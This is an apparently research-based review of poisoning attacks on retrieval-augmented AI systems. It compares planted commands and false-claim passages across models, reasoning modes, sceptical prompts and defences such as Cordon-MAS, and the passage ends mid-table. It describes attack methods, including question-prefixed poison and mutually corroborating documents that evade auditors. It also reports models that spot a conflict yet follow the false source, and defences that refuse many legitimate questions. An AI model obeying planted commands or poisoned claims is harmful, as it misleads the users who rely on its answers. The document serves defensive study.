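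Wu and colleagues also tested older attacks on Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini. The results are averages over the four sets of claims, with one poisoned passage per claim and ten passages retrieved.

| Poisoned passage | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted command | 40% | 14% | 18% |
| PoisonedRAG false claim | 47% | 27% | 41% |
| Wu and colleagues' own false claim | 53% | 38% | 48% |

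o1-mini resisted commands much better than Llama did, and was only slightly better with false claims. This is the same pattern as in Song and colleagues' experiment. But GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, resisted commands at least as well as o1-mini and resisted false claims better. A model can therefore learn to ignore planted commands without learning to reason at length.

Planting five commands per claim instead of one lowered the success rate against Llama from 40% to 25%, perhaps because repeated orders look more suspicious. But using five PoisonedRAG passages raised that attack's success rate from 47% to 59%.

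GPT-4o may have had an unfair advantage in this comparison. Wu and colleagues chose the attacker's target by reversing the verdict the system gave without poisoning, and GPT-4o was their default model for that step. If they used its verdicts for every model, then a model that already disagreed with GPT-4o would have been counted as successfully attacked on some claims before it read any poisoned text. This could explain part of GPT-4o's lead over o1-mini, but it wouldn't explain why o1-mini and Llama differ so much more on commands than on false claims.

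### Do the poisoned documents give themselves away?

Even a false claim that contains no instructions may have surface marks that reveal it as part of an attack. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, October 2026) points out that PoisonedRAG's published code puts the exact target question at the start of every poisoned passage. This helps the retriever find the passage, but few real pages begin with a user's question word for word. The paper confirmed that 8 of 21 published evaluations of defences used poison with this mark. Another 5 used poison with a different mark, such as unusual length or repeated text. In one of these, word count alone separated poisoned passages from clean ones almost perfectly.

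To test how much a defence could depend on the question appearing in PoisonedRAG's passages, they deleted it and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages. They then ran RAGuard, a filter that screens documents before the answering model sees them. RAGuard missed 19% of the poisoned passages with the question in place and 76% without it. Its ability to rank poisoned passages as more suspicious than clean ones fell less sharply, from 0.953 to 0.758 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

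Kumar and Sahaym tested filters of this kind but did not test reasoning models. A model that examines its sources one by one could still pick up on the same mark. It might reject a passage because it repeats the user's question, without evaluating the claim. The passages given to standard models carry the mark too, so it doesn't automatically favour one side in a comparison. But if reasoning models make better use of it, that advantage would disappear against an attacker who left the question out, and it wouldn't help with ordinary misinformation, which doesn't carry the mark.

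The question at the start of the false texts probably doesn't explain the results on Zhang, Xin and colleagues' expanded collections, because they put it at the start of the added true texts too, so it no longer distinguished true from false. It is less clear whether it affected Song and colleagues' experiment. They describe how a language model wrote the PoisonedRAG passages, but not whether they then added the question. Most of the passages can still be retrieved without it, so a fairly simple test would be to run the same false claims with and without the question and see whether the reasoning model's 7-point advantage changes. With only 100 questions, though, that change would also be hard to tell from chance.

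## Is reasoning the cause? The same model with reasoning on and off

Song and colleagues compared two differently trained models, so their results can't show that reasoning made the difference. Some developers now release models that users can set either to write a reasoning trace before answering or to answer directly. The model has the same stored facts and the same training in following instructions in both modes, so if its accuracy changes between them, the trace is the most likely reason.

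Experiments that compare the same model with reasoning on and off suggest that reasoning usually makes the model more accurate after it has read false text, but the gain is smaller than on questions without false text. Adding a sentence or two of advice to the prompt can make a bigger difference than turning reasoning on.

### What the switch changes

Reasoning affects both how well a model recalls facts and how it weighs documents. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 on trivia questions with reasoning on and off. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, turning reasoning on corrected 12.3% of answers and turned 5.4% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 24.7% to 31.6%. A model may therefore resist a false document better with reasoning on because it recalls more facts, even if it compares sources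 no better.

The switch also doesn't turn reasoning off completely. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B in its direct mode on mathematics. Its answers averaged 958 tokens (word fragments), against 703 for a standard Qwen model of similar size. They contained 646 words such as "wait" and "hmm", while the standard model's answers contained none. A second language model classified at least 92% of direct-mode responses from three Qwen3 models as including some reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the direct mode as a softened form of thinking. The effect may be smaller on factual questions, because mathematics problems call for more step-by-step work. Any reasoning that remains in direct mode will tend to make the comparison understate the effect of reasoning.

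Even with its reasoning fully switched off, a reasoning model would still differ from a standard one. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on direct answers only, and another on a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning traces. In direct mode, the second copy scored 77.4% on the mathematics test and the first scored 53.1%, though the second also wrote nearly seven times as much. An on/off test therefore measures the effect of writing the trace, but not the effect of reasoning training on direct answers, which a buyer choosing between a reasoning model and a standard one would also get.

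### Misleading snippets

The largest on/off test with false text is SciAux, which Zhao and colleagues published in September 2025. They took 6,828 multiple-choice questions from an existing set covering subjects such as biology, physics and figurative language. For each question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two helpful snippets, two irrelevant ones and two misleading ones, averaging about 35 tokens. Qwen3-8B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B then answered with reasoning on and off. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

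| Snippets in the prompt | Qwen, off | Qwen, on | Hunyuan, off | Hunyuan, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.35 | 96.22 | 70.09 | 83.06 |
| One helpful | 90.28 | 97.06 | 81.62 | 89.29 |
| One misleading (first version) | 76.20 | 79.87 | 69.70 | 71.15 |
| One misleading (second version) | 74.34 | 77.30 | 63.50 | 68.61 |
| Two misleading | 74.87 | 77.03 | 63.59 | 62.48 |
| One helpful, one misleading | 85.76 | 93.01 | 74.40 | 83.26 |
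| One irrelevant, one misleading | 78.94 | 84.31 | 69.93 | 72.22 |

With the first misleading snippet, Qwen's accuracy falls from 96.22 to 79.87 with reasoning on and from 86.35 to 76.20 with it off. The drop is 6.2 points larger with reasoning on (16.35 versus 10.15), but accuracy is still 3.67 points higher. Given the number of questions, the margin of error on that 3.67-point gap is about 1.4 points.

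When a system has retrieved a false page, it is more accurate with reasoning on (79.87%) than off (76.20%). Zhao and colleagues' claim that thinking amplifies the damage refers to how far accuracy falls from its level without the page. Users care more about the accuracy that remains, since they can't undo the retrieval.

The extra loss is also the amount by which the advantage of reasoning shrinks:

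(96.22 − 79.87) − (86.35 − 76.20) = (96.22 − 86.35) − (79.87 − 76.20) = 6.20

So "reasoning amplifies the harm" and "false information removes nearly two-thirds of the benefit of reasoning" describe the same result. The loss is still the right figure for some decisions. For example, an operator deciding whether to pay for a cleaner collection could gain 16 points from it with reasoning on, but only 10 with reasoning off.

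### Does the larger loss mean that reasoning is more gullible?

Qwen lost more accuracy with reasoning on, and its higher starting accuracy explains little of the difference. With reasoning off, the misleading snippet removed 11.8% of Qwen's original accuracy. The same share with reasoning on would have been 11.3 points, but the actual loss was 16.35 points.

Another possibility is that, with reasoning on, the model mainly lost answers it could get only by reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report that, without snippets, Qwen got 85.31% of questions right in both modes and another 10.91% right only with reasoning on. Those 10.91% are presumably harder, and a false snippet might easily tip the model back to a wrong answer. There are more than enough of them to account for the whole 6.2-point difference.

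The fairest comparison would use only the questions that both modes answer correctly without a snippet. Based on the published totals, the misleading snippet lowered accuracy on those questions by between 5.4 and 20.1 points with reasoning and between 9.1 and 23.8 points with direct answering, measured as a share of all questions. These ranges overlap so much that either mode could be the more easily misled. The individual answers would show which one was, but Zhao and colleagues break down their results by question only for the condition without snippets.

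Reasoning ended with the higher score in every case except Hunyuan's. With two misleading snippets, Hunyuan scored 62.48% with reasoning on and 63.59% with it off. That difference of 1.1 points is within the margin of error of about 1.6, if the two runs count as independent samples. With only the first misleading snippet, reasoning led by 1.45 points, which is also within the margin. So for this model, a prompt containing only false information can eliminate reasoning's advantage, which was 13 points on clean questions.

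### When the prompt also contains the truth

The condition that pairs a helpful snippet with a misleading one is closest to ordinary retrieval. Qwen scored 93.01% with reasoning on and 85.76% with it off, so most of the advantage from reasoning remained. In the item about Rebecca's Bistro, for example, the first helpful snippet defines a paradox correctly, while the first misleading one defines it as a form of exaggeration. Comparing the two definitions gives a model some basis for choosing between them.

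The extra loss from reasoning also disappears here. Adding the misleading snippet to the helpful one lowered Qwen's score by 4.1 points with reasoning on and 4.5 with it off, and Hunyuan's by 6.0 and 7.2. The differences between the modes are small enough to be chance. This result fits Song and colleagues' account of how a reasoning trace works, since comparing evidence can only help when some of it is true.

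These results may not carry over to poisoned retrieval. Zhao and colleagues put the snippets directly into the prompt, without a retriever. They had told Gemini to write general statements without analysing the specific question, whereas a planted false claim normally states the attacker's answer outright. The multiple-choice format also shows the model the correct answer among the options, which a search system doesn't do. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026.

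### Larger models and conflicting documents

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 685 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off. They gave it 20 documents with each question, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document at five positions in the prompt. With reasoning on, accuracy depended less on that document's position. This could help against poisoning, which they didn't test, because a document written to match a question often comes first in the retriever's ranking.

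They then looked at 65 questions on which the reasoning mode did better and sorted them by what had gone wrong in the direct mode. In 38.4% of them (25 questions), the direct mode had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting information. In another 27.7% it had missed the most relevant document, and in the rest they found no clear explanation.

This is direct evidence that a trace can help a model resolve conflicts between documents. But Li and colleagues selected only questions where reasoning did better, and they don't report how often reasoning turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The other 19 documents were random texts from the same question set, so any conflict was accidental. A planted document would contradict the true one on the point in question, and would probably be more persuasive.

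In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models 200 factual questions in May 2026, each with a document asserting a plausible wrong answer. Half the questions were about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the test with reasoning on and off, giving about 600 responses in each mode. Gemini gave the document's answer more often with reasoning on (298 times, versus 286 with it off), while Claude gave it less often (262 versus 284).

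With reasoning on, Gemini followed the false document slightly more often and Claude slightly less, but neither change is clearly larger than chance. The counts include the prompts, a third of the total, that told the models to answer only from the document, which they nearly always did. More importantly, the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking even when the reasoning feature was off. Because both versions wrote out some reasoning, the test doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning. It shows only that a hidden trace adds little to visible reasoning.

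The same study casts doubt on whether the written reasoning determines the answer. In 71 cases, a model accepted the false answer under one of two prompts and rejected it under the other. One prompt presented the document as a source the user had found, while the other asked for the model's own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar as in pairs where the answer stayed the same (0.784 against 0.817, where 1 means identical). These scores are weak evidence by themselves, because two texts about the same subject will naturally resemble each other. But in one pair, Claude recalled both times that Tsutomu Seki was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet and taught guitar, yet accepted a document calling him a politician under only one prompt, so the recalled facts didn't determine its answer.

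Differences between reasoning models can also be larger than any effect of turning reasoning on or off. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) took problems that require several documents and added a distracting passage written to resemble the question. Accuracy fell by 51 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 7 for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 for gpt-oss-120b. All three reason at length, so reasoning alone can't explain why Gemini's accuracy fell so much more. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy with distractors fell as reasoning traces grew longer. Longer reasoning may not be the cause, because models tend to write more when a question is hard.

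Switching reasoning on does not reliably improve a model's judgement of sources. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that four models gave impossible statistics about as much weight as valid ones, whether reasoning was on or off.

Reasoning can also change what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 13 models with switchable reasoning about items added to the game Minecraft after the document collection's cut-off date. For most models, the right response was to admit ignorance. Without retrieval, reasoning significantly reduced these admissions in eight models, by 14 points on average, and increased them in none. Instead, the models often said the item didn't exist. With retrieval, the effect varied by model. None of the documents were poisoned, but a model that treats unfamiliar things as false might do well on a poisoning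 test and then reject a true page about something new.

### A sceptical instruction as the rival cause

A system's prompt can include an instruction to distrust what the model retrieves. If only one of two experiments uses such an instruction, the difference in their results may look like an effect of reasoning.

*DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the system prompt affects the success of five earlier attacks, one using planted commands and four using false claims. The tests varied three instructions: to keep the answer short, to check the retrieved text for false information, and to use real-world knowledge. The paper reports that commonly used defensive prompts cut the attacks' average success rate from 82.3% to 22.3%. The main results cover DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Max, and the full results add DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ.

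The table averages the full results over the five attacks, all on Natural Questions.

| Model | Short answers only | No added instruction | Check the text and use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 71.6% | 44.8% | 20.2% |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 68.6% | 44.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.6% | 51.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen-Max | 76.8% | 65.8% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6% | 73.8% | 38.8% |
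| All five | 73.6% | 56.0% | 22.9% |

Across all models and attacks, the rate falls from 73.6% to 22.9%, a somewhat smaller drop than the headline figures suggest. About a third of the drop comes from removing the request for short answers, without any instruction to be sceptical. Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG prompt also asked for short answers, so their well-known success rates may partly reflect that request. A short answer leaves no room to mention a conflict, so a model that might have hedged has to commit to one answer.

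DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 make the closest comparison, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. With no added instruction, the attacks succeeded 7 points less often against R1. Nearly all of that gap comes from planted commands, which succeeded 26% of the time against R1 and 55% against V3. For the four kinds of false claim, the averages were 49.5% and 51.0%. Song and colleagues found the same pattern with much smaller models. (Dai and colleagues print one of R1's other results for planted commands as 38% in one table and 21% in another, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.)

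The two sceptical instructions, by contrast, lowered the attacks' average success rate against V3 by 36 points, and V3 then did slightly better than R1. A standard model with a sceptical prompt was therefore much safer against these attacks than a reasoning model without one. We can't learn much about the effect of reasoning from an experiment that doesn't keep the system prompt constant.

The tables cover attack success and retrieval but not accuracy on clean documents, so they don't show the harm scepticism can do. Many of the answers in Natural Questions are facts that a large model already knows, so telling it to use its own knowledge works well. The same instruction could do harm when the documents are a company's private files or today's news, which the model can't know from training.

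Sceptical prompts go back at least to December 2024, when Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested one on the standard models of the time in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It generally helped stronger models, such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but could make GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model worse. Even with the prompt, the models did worse after reading one false passage than with no documents. Su and colleagues thought the benefit depended on a model's ability to reason. But the stronger models also knew more, which would help just as much when the prompt tells a model to rely on its own judgement.

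Newer work shows that the instruction can fail badly. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) told five models that the supplied text might be misleading and that they should put factual accuracy first. They then added a method that steers each model, as it writes, towards the answer it would give without the text. This raised accuracy on false contexts by up to 65.4 points over the instruction alone. In the worst case, the model could often have answered correctly from memory, but the instruction didn't get it to. Lee and colleagues also found prompting unreliable against distractors. It changed the average score of the small Qwen3-4B by between −6% and +2%, depending on the kind of distractor.

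A sceptical instruction and a reasoning trace may partly have the same effect, since both encourage a model to check a document before relying on it. If so, the instruction should help less when a model already reasons. In Dai and colleagues' results, it lowered attack success by about 25 points for each of the two reasoning models and by 35 to 45 points for the three standard ones. But the reasoning models started from lower rates, and the gap is much less consistent when the reductions are measured proportionally: 55% for R1 and 57% for QwQ, against 47% for GPT-4o mini and about 70% for V3 and Qwen-Max. A better test would use a single model with reasoning switched on and off, with and without the instruction in each mode, on poisoned documents retrieved alongside true ones.

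## Does noticing a false document stop the model from using it?

A reasoning trace or a sceptical instruction protects the user only if the model acts on the doubts raised. For example, the model might write that one retrieved page gives 1951 and contradicts the other four, then answer 1951 anyway. Yu and colleagues, who proposed Cordon-MAS, call this the monitoring-control gap. The terms come from cognitive science, where monitoring means noticing that you may be wrong and control means changing your behaviour as a result.

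To measure whether noticing a false document stops the model from using it, an experiment needs three figures from the same questions: how often the model flags the document, how often it follows the document after flagging it, and how often it follows the document without flagging it. If the last two are equal, noticing makes no difference. Few experiments report all three.

### Telling a model to check for contradictions

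Yu and colleagues tested two prompt-based defences on DeepSeek-Chat, using 50 questions from Natural Questions and 50 from SciFact, a set of scientific claims. One prompt told the model to look for contradictions among the retrieved documents, ignore suspicious information, and lean towards "I don't know" when sources conflicted. The other defence used two calls. The model first classified the whole set of documents as dangerous or safe, and if it classified them as dangerous, it answered from its own knowledge in the second call. A judge model checked whether each response endorsed the attacker's claim.

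| Defence | ASR, SciFact | ASR, Natural Questions | Mean ASR | "I don't know", poisoned questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 14% | 34% | 0% |
| Contradiction-checking prompt | 40% | 8% | 24% | 82% |
| Separate danger check | 14% | 6% | 10% | 36% |

The checking prompt lowered the attack success rate by only 10 points. With 100 questions per condition, the margin of error is about 12 points if the runs are treated as independent samples, so the drop could be due to chance.

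Yu and colleagues conclude that the model endorsed the false document in 24% of cases despite noticing contradictions as it reasoned. But they don't report how often the reasoning mentioned a contradiction, so in many of those cases the model may have missed the conflict. The 82% and 24% figures also add up to 106%, so at least 6% of responses must count as both, although the judge had instructions to treat "I don't know" as a rejection.

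The two-call defence is more informative because it used the same model and questions, but the system's design determined what happened after a verdict of "dangerous", instead of leaving it to the model as it continued writing. Attack success fell to 10%, which suggests that detection protects much better when it triggers a fixed response. However, the second call also told the model to rely on its own knowledge, which may explain part of the result, since Dai and colleagues found that a similar instruction helps with well-known facts.

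These results don't directly concern reasoning models, because the "reasoning" was ordinary step-by-step text that the prompt asked for. Yu and colleagues cite the DeepSeek-V3 report for DeepSeek-Chat and mention no thinking mode. They repeated part of the study with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, which are standard models.

### Counting doubts and dangerous answers separately

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, does count both. It tested models in four-turn conversations about health, technical safety, finance and the environment. The system retrieved five documents at each turn and kept the earlier ones in the prompt, with misleading evidence mixed in. The model had to reconcile the conflicting evidence in the third turn and say what to do in the fourth. A program searched the third response for words that signal a contradiction,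 and a judge model rated whether the fourth was dangerous.

| Model | Acknowledged a conflict | Gave a dangerous recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 39% |

Within each of the four models, dangerous recommendations were about as common when the model acknowledged a conflict as when it didn't, with differences of no more than 10 points. In two larger Qwen models, they were more common after an acknowledgement. The model that acknowledged conflicts most often also gave the most dangerous advice, but this is weaker evidence about whether acknowledgement helps because it compares different models.

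When Yu and colleagues changed the prompt to let models express uncertainty, the effects were mixed. Qwen2.5-7B's acknowledgements rose from 51% to 87%, and its dangerous recommendations fell from 67% to 35%. Llama's acknowledgements rose from 24% to 92%, but its dangerous recommendations also rose, from 39% to 47%.

The measurements are crude. The word "however" alone accounted for 41–68% of the acknowledgements. The main judge barely agreed with human raters (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and greatly overestimated danger. Random errors of this kind make any real relationship look weaker, so the study could easily have found no relationship even if noticing a conflict did make models safer. Yu and colleagues describe the paper as a qualitative diagnosis.

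The human labels are more persuasive, although they cover fewer responses. When a recommendation acknowledged a contradiction, human raters still judged it dangerous 33% of the time for the smallest Qwen model and 91% of the time for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. The largest model could evidently mention a conflict and then disregard it. These are all standard models, so the trend with size may not hold for models trained to reason.

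Yu and colleagues also argue that the models represent the danger internally but fail to use it. A simple classifier applied to Qwen2.5-7B's internal state at the third turn predicted a dangerous recommendation at the fourth with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the classifier was most accurate at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, so it may have detected the wording of the prompt rather than anything like a judgement about danger.

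### The Cordon Principle

Cordon-MAS is the group's answer to the gap. It follows what they call the Cordon Principle: no component that writes the final answer may read untrusted text. Four components share the work, each with access to less than the one before:

- The Extractor reads the retrieved documents and turns them into short claims. "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes a record with an entity (Coltsfoot), a relation (supports) and an object (sleep).
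- The Auditor sees only these records and rejects the risky ones.
- The Gate decides whether the surviving claims are enough to answer the question.
- The Synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims.

The Auditor scores each claim with

R = I × (1 − S),

where I is how much the answer changes when the claim is removed, and S is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. Both run from 0 to 1, and the Auditor rejects a claim if R is above 0.65. Suppose 1951 appears in one document only and removing it changes the answer a great deal, so that I = 0.9 and S = 0. Then R = 0.9 and the claim fails. If three-quarters of the other claims agreed with it, R would be about 0.23 and it would pass.

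The formula does not account for whether a claim is true, so a correct claim that appears in only one document and settles the question also scores 0.9 and fails. When Yu and colleagues planted documents that corroborated one another, 70.3% of the attempts got past the Auditor.

Across five question sets, attack success fell from 27.5% without the defense to 2.1% with it. Detection accounts for only part of this drop, because on average only 28% of the retrieved poisoned documents yielded a claim for the Auditor to examine. The rest dropped out during extraction.

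However, the system answered only 60% of questions when the collection contained no poisoned documents. Its answers were correct more often than the undefended system's, so the share of questions answered correctly fell by less than 40 points. The figures below are the share of questions answered multiplied by the share of those answers that were correct, for the three sets where both are available.

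| Question set | Correct, undefended | Answered by Cordon-MAS | Correct when answered | Correct overall, Cordon-MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 46% | 74% | 86% | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 66% | 50% | 78% | 39% |
| MS MARCO | 67% | 79% | 81% | 64% |

On SciFact, the defence produced more correct answers and better protection. On Natural Questions, it reduced correct answers on clean documents by 27 points to prevent an attack that succeeded only 8% of the time. A hospital might accept that loss because a refusal is safer than a confident error, but few operators of a general search assistant would.

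The 2.1% attack success rate also did not hold when Yu and colleagues repeated the SciFact test with about 100 new questions. The attack succeeded on 46.9% of them against the original Auditor, and on 65.3% with no defense. An improved Auditor, which also asks whether a claim fits the model's own knowledge, lowered the rate to 26.5%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference between the samples mainly to the new questions, which brought in more poisoned documents that agreed with one another, and they consider the larger sample more reliable.

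### Does reading a document mean being influenced by it?

Yu and colleagues conclude from an informal argument about attention that prompts can't close the gap. However a passage affects a model's internal state, the answer may stay the same. At the last step, a language model gives each possible continuation a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the only two candidates are 1932 and 1951, the probability of 1932 is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is its score minus the score of 1951. If the poisoned page lowers d from 4 to 1.5, the probability of 1932 falls from 98% to 82%. A system that always outputs the most likely answer would still output 1932, but one that picks at random according to the probabilities would output 1951 about 18% of the time instead of 2%.

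How far a page changes the scores therefore has to be measured. In some of Yu and colleagues' results, a poisoned page didn't change them enough to produce a wrong answer. One such page placed tracheids, the water-carrying cells of plants, in the wrong tissue, but the undefended system read it and still named the correct one. On Natural Questions, that system resisted most attacks even with the poisoned text in its context.

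The argument would also count against their own design, because the Extractor and the Auditor are both language models that read material that came from the attacker. If reading such material were enough to corrupt a model's judgement, the Auditor's verdicts would be unreliable too. The better argument for isolation is that a short record gives an attacker fewer ways to persuade or command a model than free text does.

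### Impossible statistics

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* used keywords to detect doubt. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley instead tested whether six models identified a specific flaw. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think, all with reasoning turned on in the main tests.

Each model acted as an assistant in a workplace chat where four sources gave conflicting estimates. In one scenario, the question was what share of its customers a company keeps. An analyst disagreed with everyone else and described a method based on 2,400 accounts. In one version the analyst's 75% came with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78%, and in another with an interval of 74.97–75.03%. The narrow interval is impossible. With 2,400 accounts, the margin should be about

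1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2400) = 0.017,

or 1.7 points either side, which makes the true interval nearly 60 times wider. A marketing scenario used a p-value smaller than the experiment could produce, and a public health scenario used an implausibly high correlation.

When the models reviewed the analyst's claim by itself, all six identified the flawed interval at least 95% of the time. Five of them identified the public health flaw in 75–97% of reviews, and GPT-5.4 did so in 20%. The models identified the marketing flaw much less often, in 0–23% of reviews. These figures count only reviews that named the specific flaw. The models also criticised every valid claim, so counting any objection would not have shown whether they could tell flawed claims from valid ones.

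In the chat, Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's pull as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources).

A score of 0 means the model sided with the others, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. Adding valid statistics to the description of the method raised the score, and adding impossible statistics raised it by about 74% as much.

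A judge model then read the reasoning traces. The table shows how often each of the three Claude models questioned the impossible statistic in its trace, and how often it still endorsed the analyst after doing so.

| Model | Customers: questioned | Customers: then endorsed | Marketing: questioned | Marketing: then endorsed | Health: questioned | Health: then endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
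| Opus 4.5 | 15.4% | 65% | 1.3% | 84% | 1.7% | 89% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 48% | 2.4% | 96% | 2.3% | 87% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23.7% | 77% | 0.8% | 88% | 6.3% | 96% |

Opus caught the impossible interval every time it was asked to review it, but questioned it in only 15% of chats. It usually failed because it didn't notice the problem, not because it noticed and ignored it. A reasoning trace gives the model room to check a source, but doesn't ensure that it checks the right thing.

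When a model raised a doubt, it still endorsed the analyst in half to three-quarters of the customer scenarios. Pradhan and Goley don't report how often models endorsed the analyst without raising a doubt, which is needed to tell whether doubting helped. They did check the judge on 100 randomly chosen traces, and it had marked 92 of them as endorsing the analyst. That sample mixes all scenarios and versions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that doubt lowered endorsement in the customer scenarios without eliminating it. The judge also agreed only moderately with a human about which traces raised doubts.

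Endorsing the analyst isn't always a mistake, either. In one trace, Sonnet called the analyst's interval unrealistically precise but still estimated 52–55%, close to the analyst's 49% and far from the other sources' average of 82%. An analyst who has examined 2,400 accounts and misreported an interval may still know more than three people who give only a number. But the model should not treat the impossible interval as a reason to trust the analyst.

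The fairer comparison is therefore with the same message without statistics. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence in the customer scenario. If all four were weighted equally, each would have 25%.

| Model | Method only | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 44% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 46% | 62% |
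| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 43% | 48% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 51% | 65% |

Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave valid statistics a good deal of credit and the impossible interval essentially none. This is close to what a careful reader would do, but it isn't visible in the 74% average over all models and scenarios. A separate test, which asked the models to name the most credible source, had a similar result. In the customer scenario, Opus chose the analyst 98% of the time when the statistics were valid and 52% when they were impossible.

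The good result didn't extend to public health. Opus identified the impossible correlation in 96% of reviews, but in the chat it gave the analyst a larger share of influence when the figure was impossible (84%) than when it was valid (75%). A correlation of 0.97 is harder to recognize as wrong than an interval of 74.97–75.03%, because it looks impressive to a reader who doesn't know what such data can normally show.

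### Selective filtering and general suspicion

A defence can reduce the influence of false documents by making the model distrust everything. To tell this apart from filtering, one has to measure the effect on true documents as well:

selectivity = fall in the influence of false evidence − fall in the influence of true evidence.

Selective filtering gives a large positive number. General suspicion gives a number near zero, even if the attack success rate drops sharply.

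The contradiction-checking prompt that Yu and colleagues tested seems to have made the model more cautious overall rather than better at rejecting false documents, since it lowered attack success by 10 points while "I don't know" answers rose from 0% to 82%. They also tested TrustRAG, an existing defence that scores documents by how well they agree. It blocked an average of 27% of clean questions but only 12% of poisoned ones.

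Pradhan and Goley tested three warnings in the system prompt. The first, general advice to think critically, had almost no effect. The second told the model to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third listed the kinds of check that would expose the flaws, though an operator normally couldn't know in advance which checks to list. The table shows how the second and third warnings changed the analyst's pull, on the scale from 0 to 1.

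| Model | Verify: impossible | Verify: valid | Checklist: impossible | Checklist: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | −0.19 | −0.16 | +0.05 | +0.10 |

Pradhan and Goley describe the result as blanket scepticism, because every model that lost trust in impossible statistics also lost some in valid ones. This description fits Sonnet and OLMo under the instruction to verify. It is less accurate for Opus, which discounted the impossible statistics by 19 points more than the valid ones, and for GPT-5.4 with the checklist, where the difference was 18 points. Both filtered selectively, though imperfectly. An operator could also realistically use the instruction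 to verify.

### Does turning reasoning on close the gap?

Four of the models, the three Claudes and Qwen3 32B, could run with reasoning on or off. Responses began with the estimate and explained it afterwards, so with reasoning off, the model had to give a number before writing anything else. This makes the comparison cleaner than Jeripity Venkata's.

With or without reasoning, the models did not separate impossible statistics from valid ones. Averaged over the three scenarios, the analyst's pull differed by at most 0.03 between the two versions for every model. In the warning experiment, the difference was larger for Sonnet's baseline, 0.64 against 0.72, so the 0.03 may not be exact. Reasoning did change how much more pull a described method with valid statistics had than a bare claim. That difference rose from 0.11 to 0.24 for Qwen, from 0.48 to 0.53 for Sonnet and from 0.48 to 0.50 for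 Opus, and fell slightly for Haiku.

Reasoning generally made the models pay more attention to signs of careful work but did not make them check the numbers. An attacker who can write like a careful analyst could exploit this. But the published comparison pools the three scenarios, including the marketing one, where the models rarely recognised the flaw even when asked. It therefore can't show whether reasoning helped in the customer scenario, where the flaw was easy to recognise and the strongest models behaved well.

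Ghassabi reported the opposite in August 2026, that reasoning models are less likely than standard ones to be influenced by documents they recognize as false. The size of that effect is unconfirmed, so it can't be compared with Pradhan and Goley's figures.

### Knowing which source is better

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) presents a benchmark that separates recognition from use more cleanly. The researchers wrote 500 fictional scenarios and tested 13 models. In the central test, two sources contradict each other. One was right on seven of eight earlier occasions, the other on four of eight. The researchers ask the model which source has the better record and, in a separate request, which report it supports. They then swap the two records and measure how far the model's choices move. A model that always follows the better source scores 100 points, and one that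 ignores the records scores 0.

| Model | Identifies the better source | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
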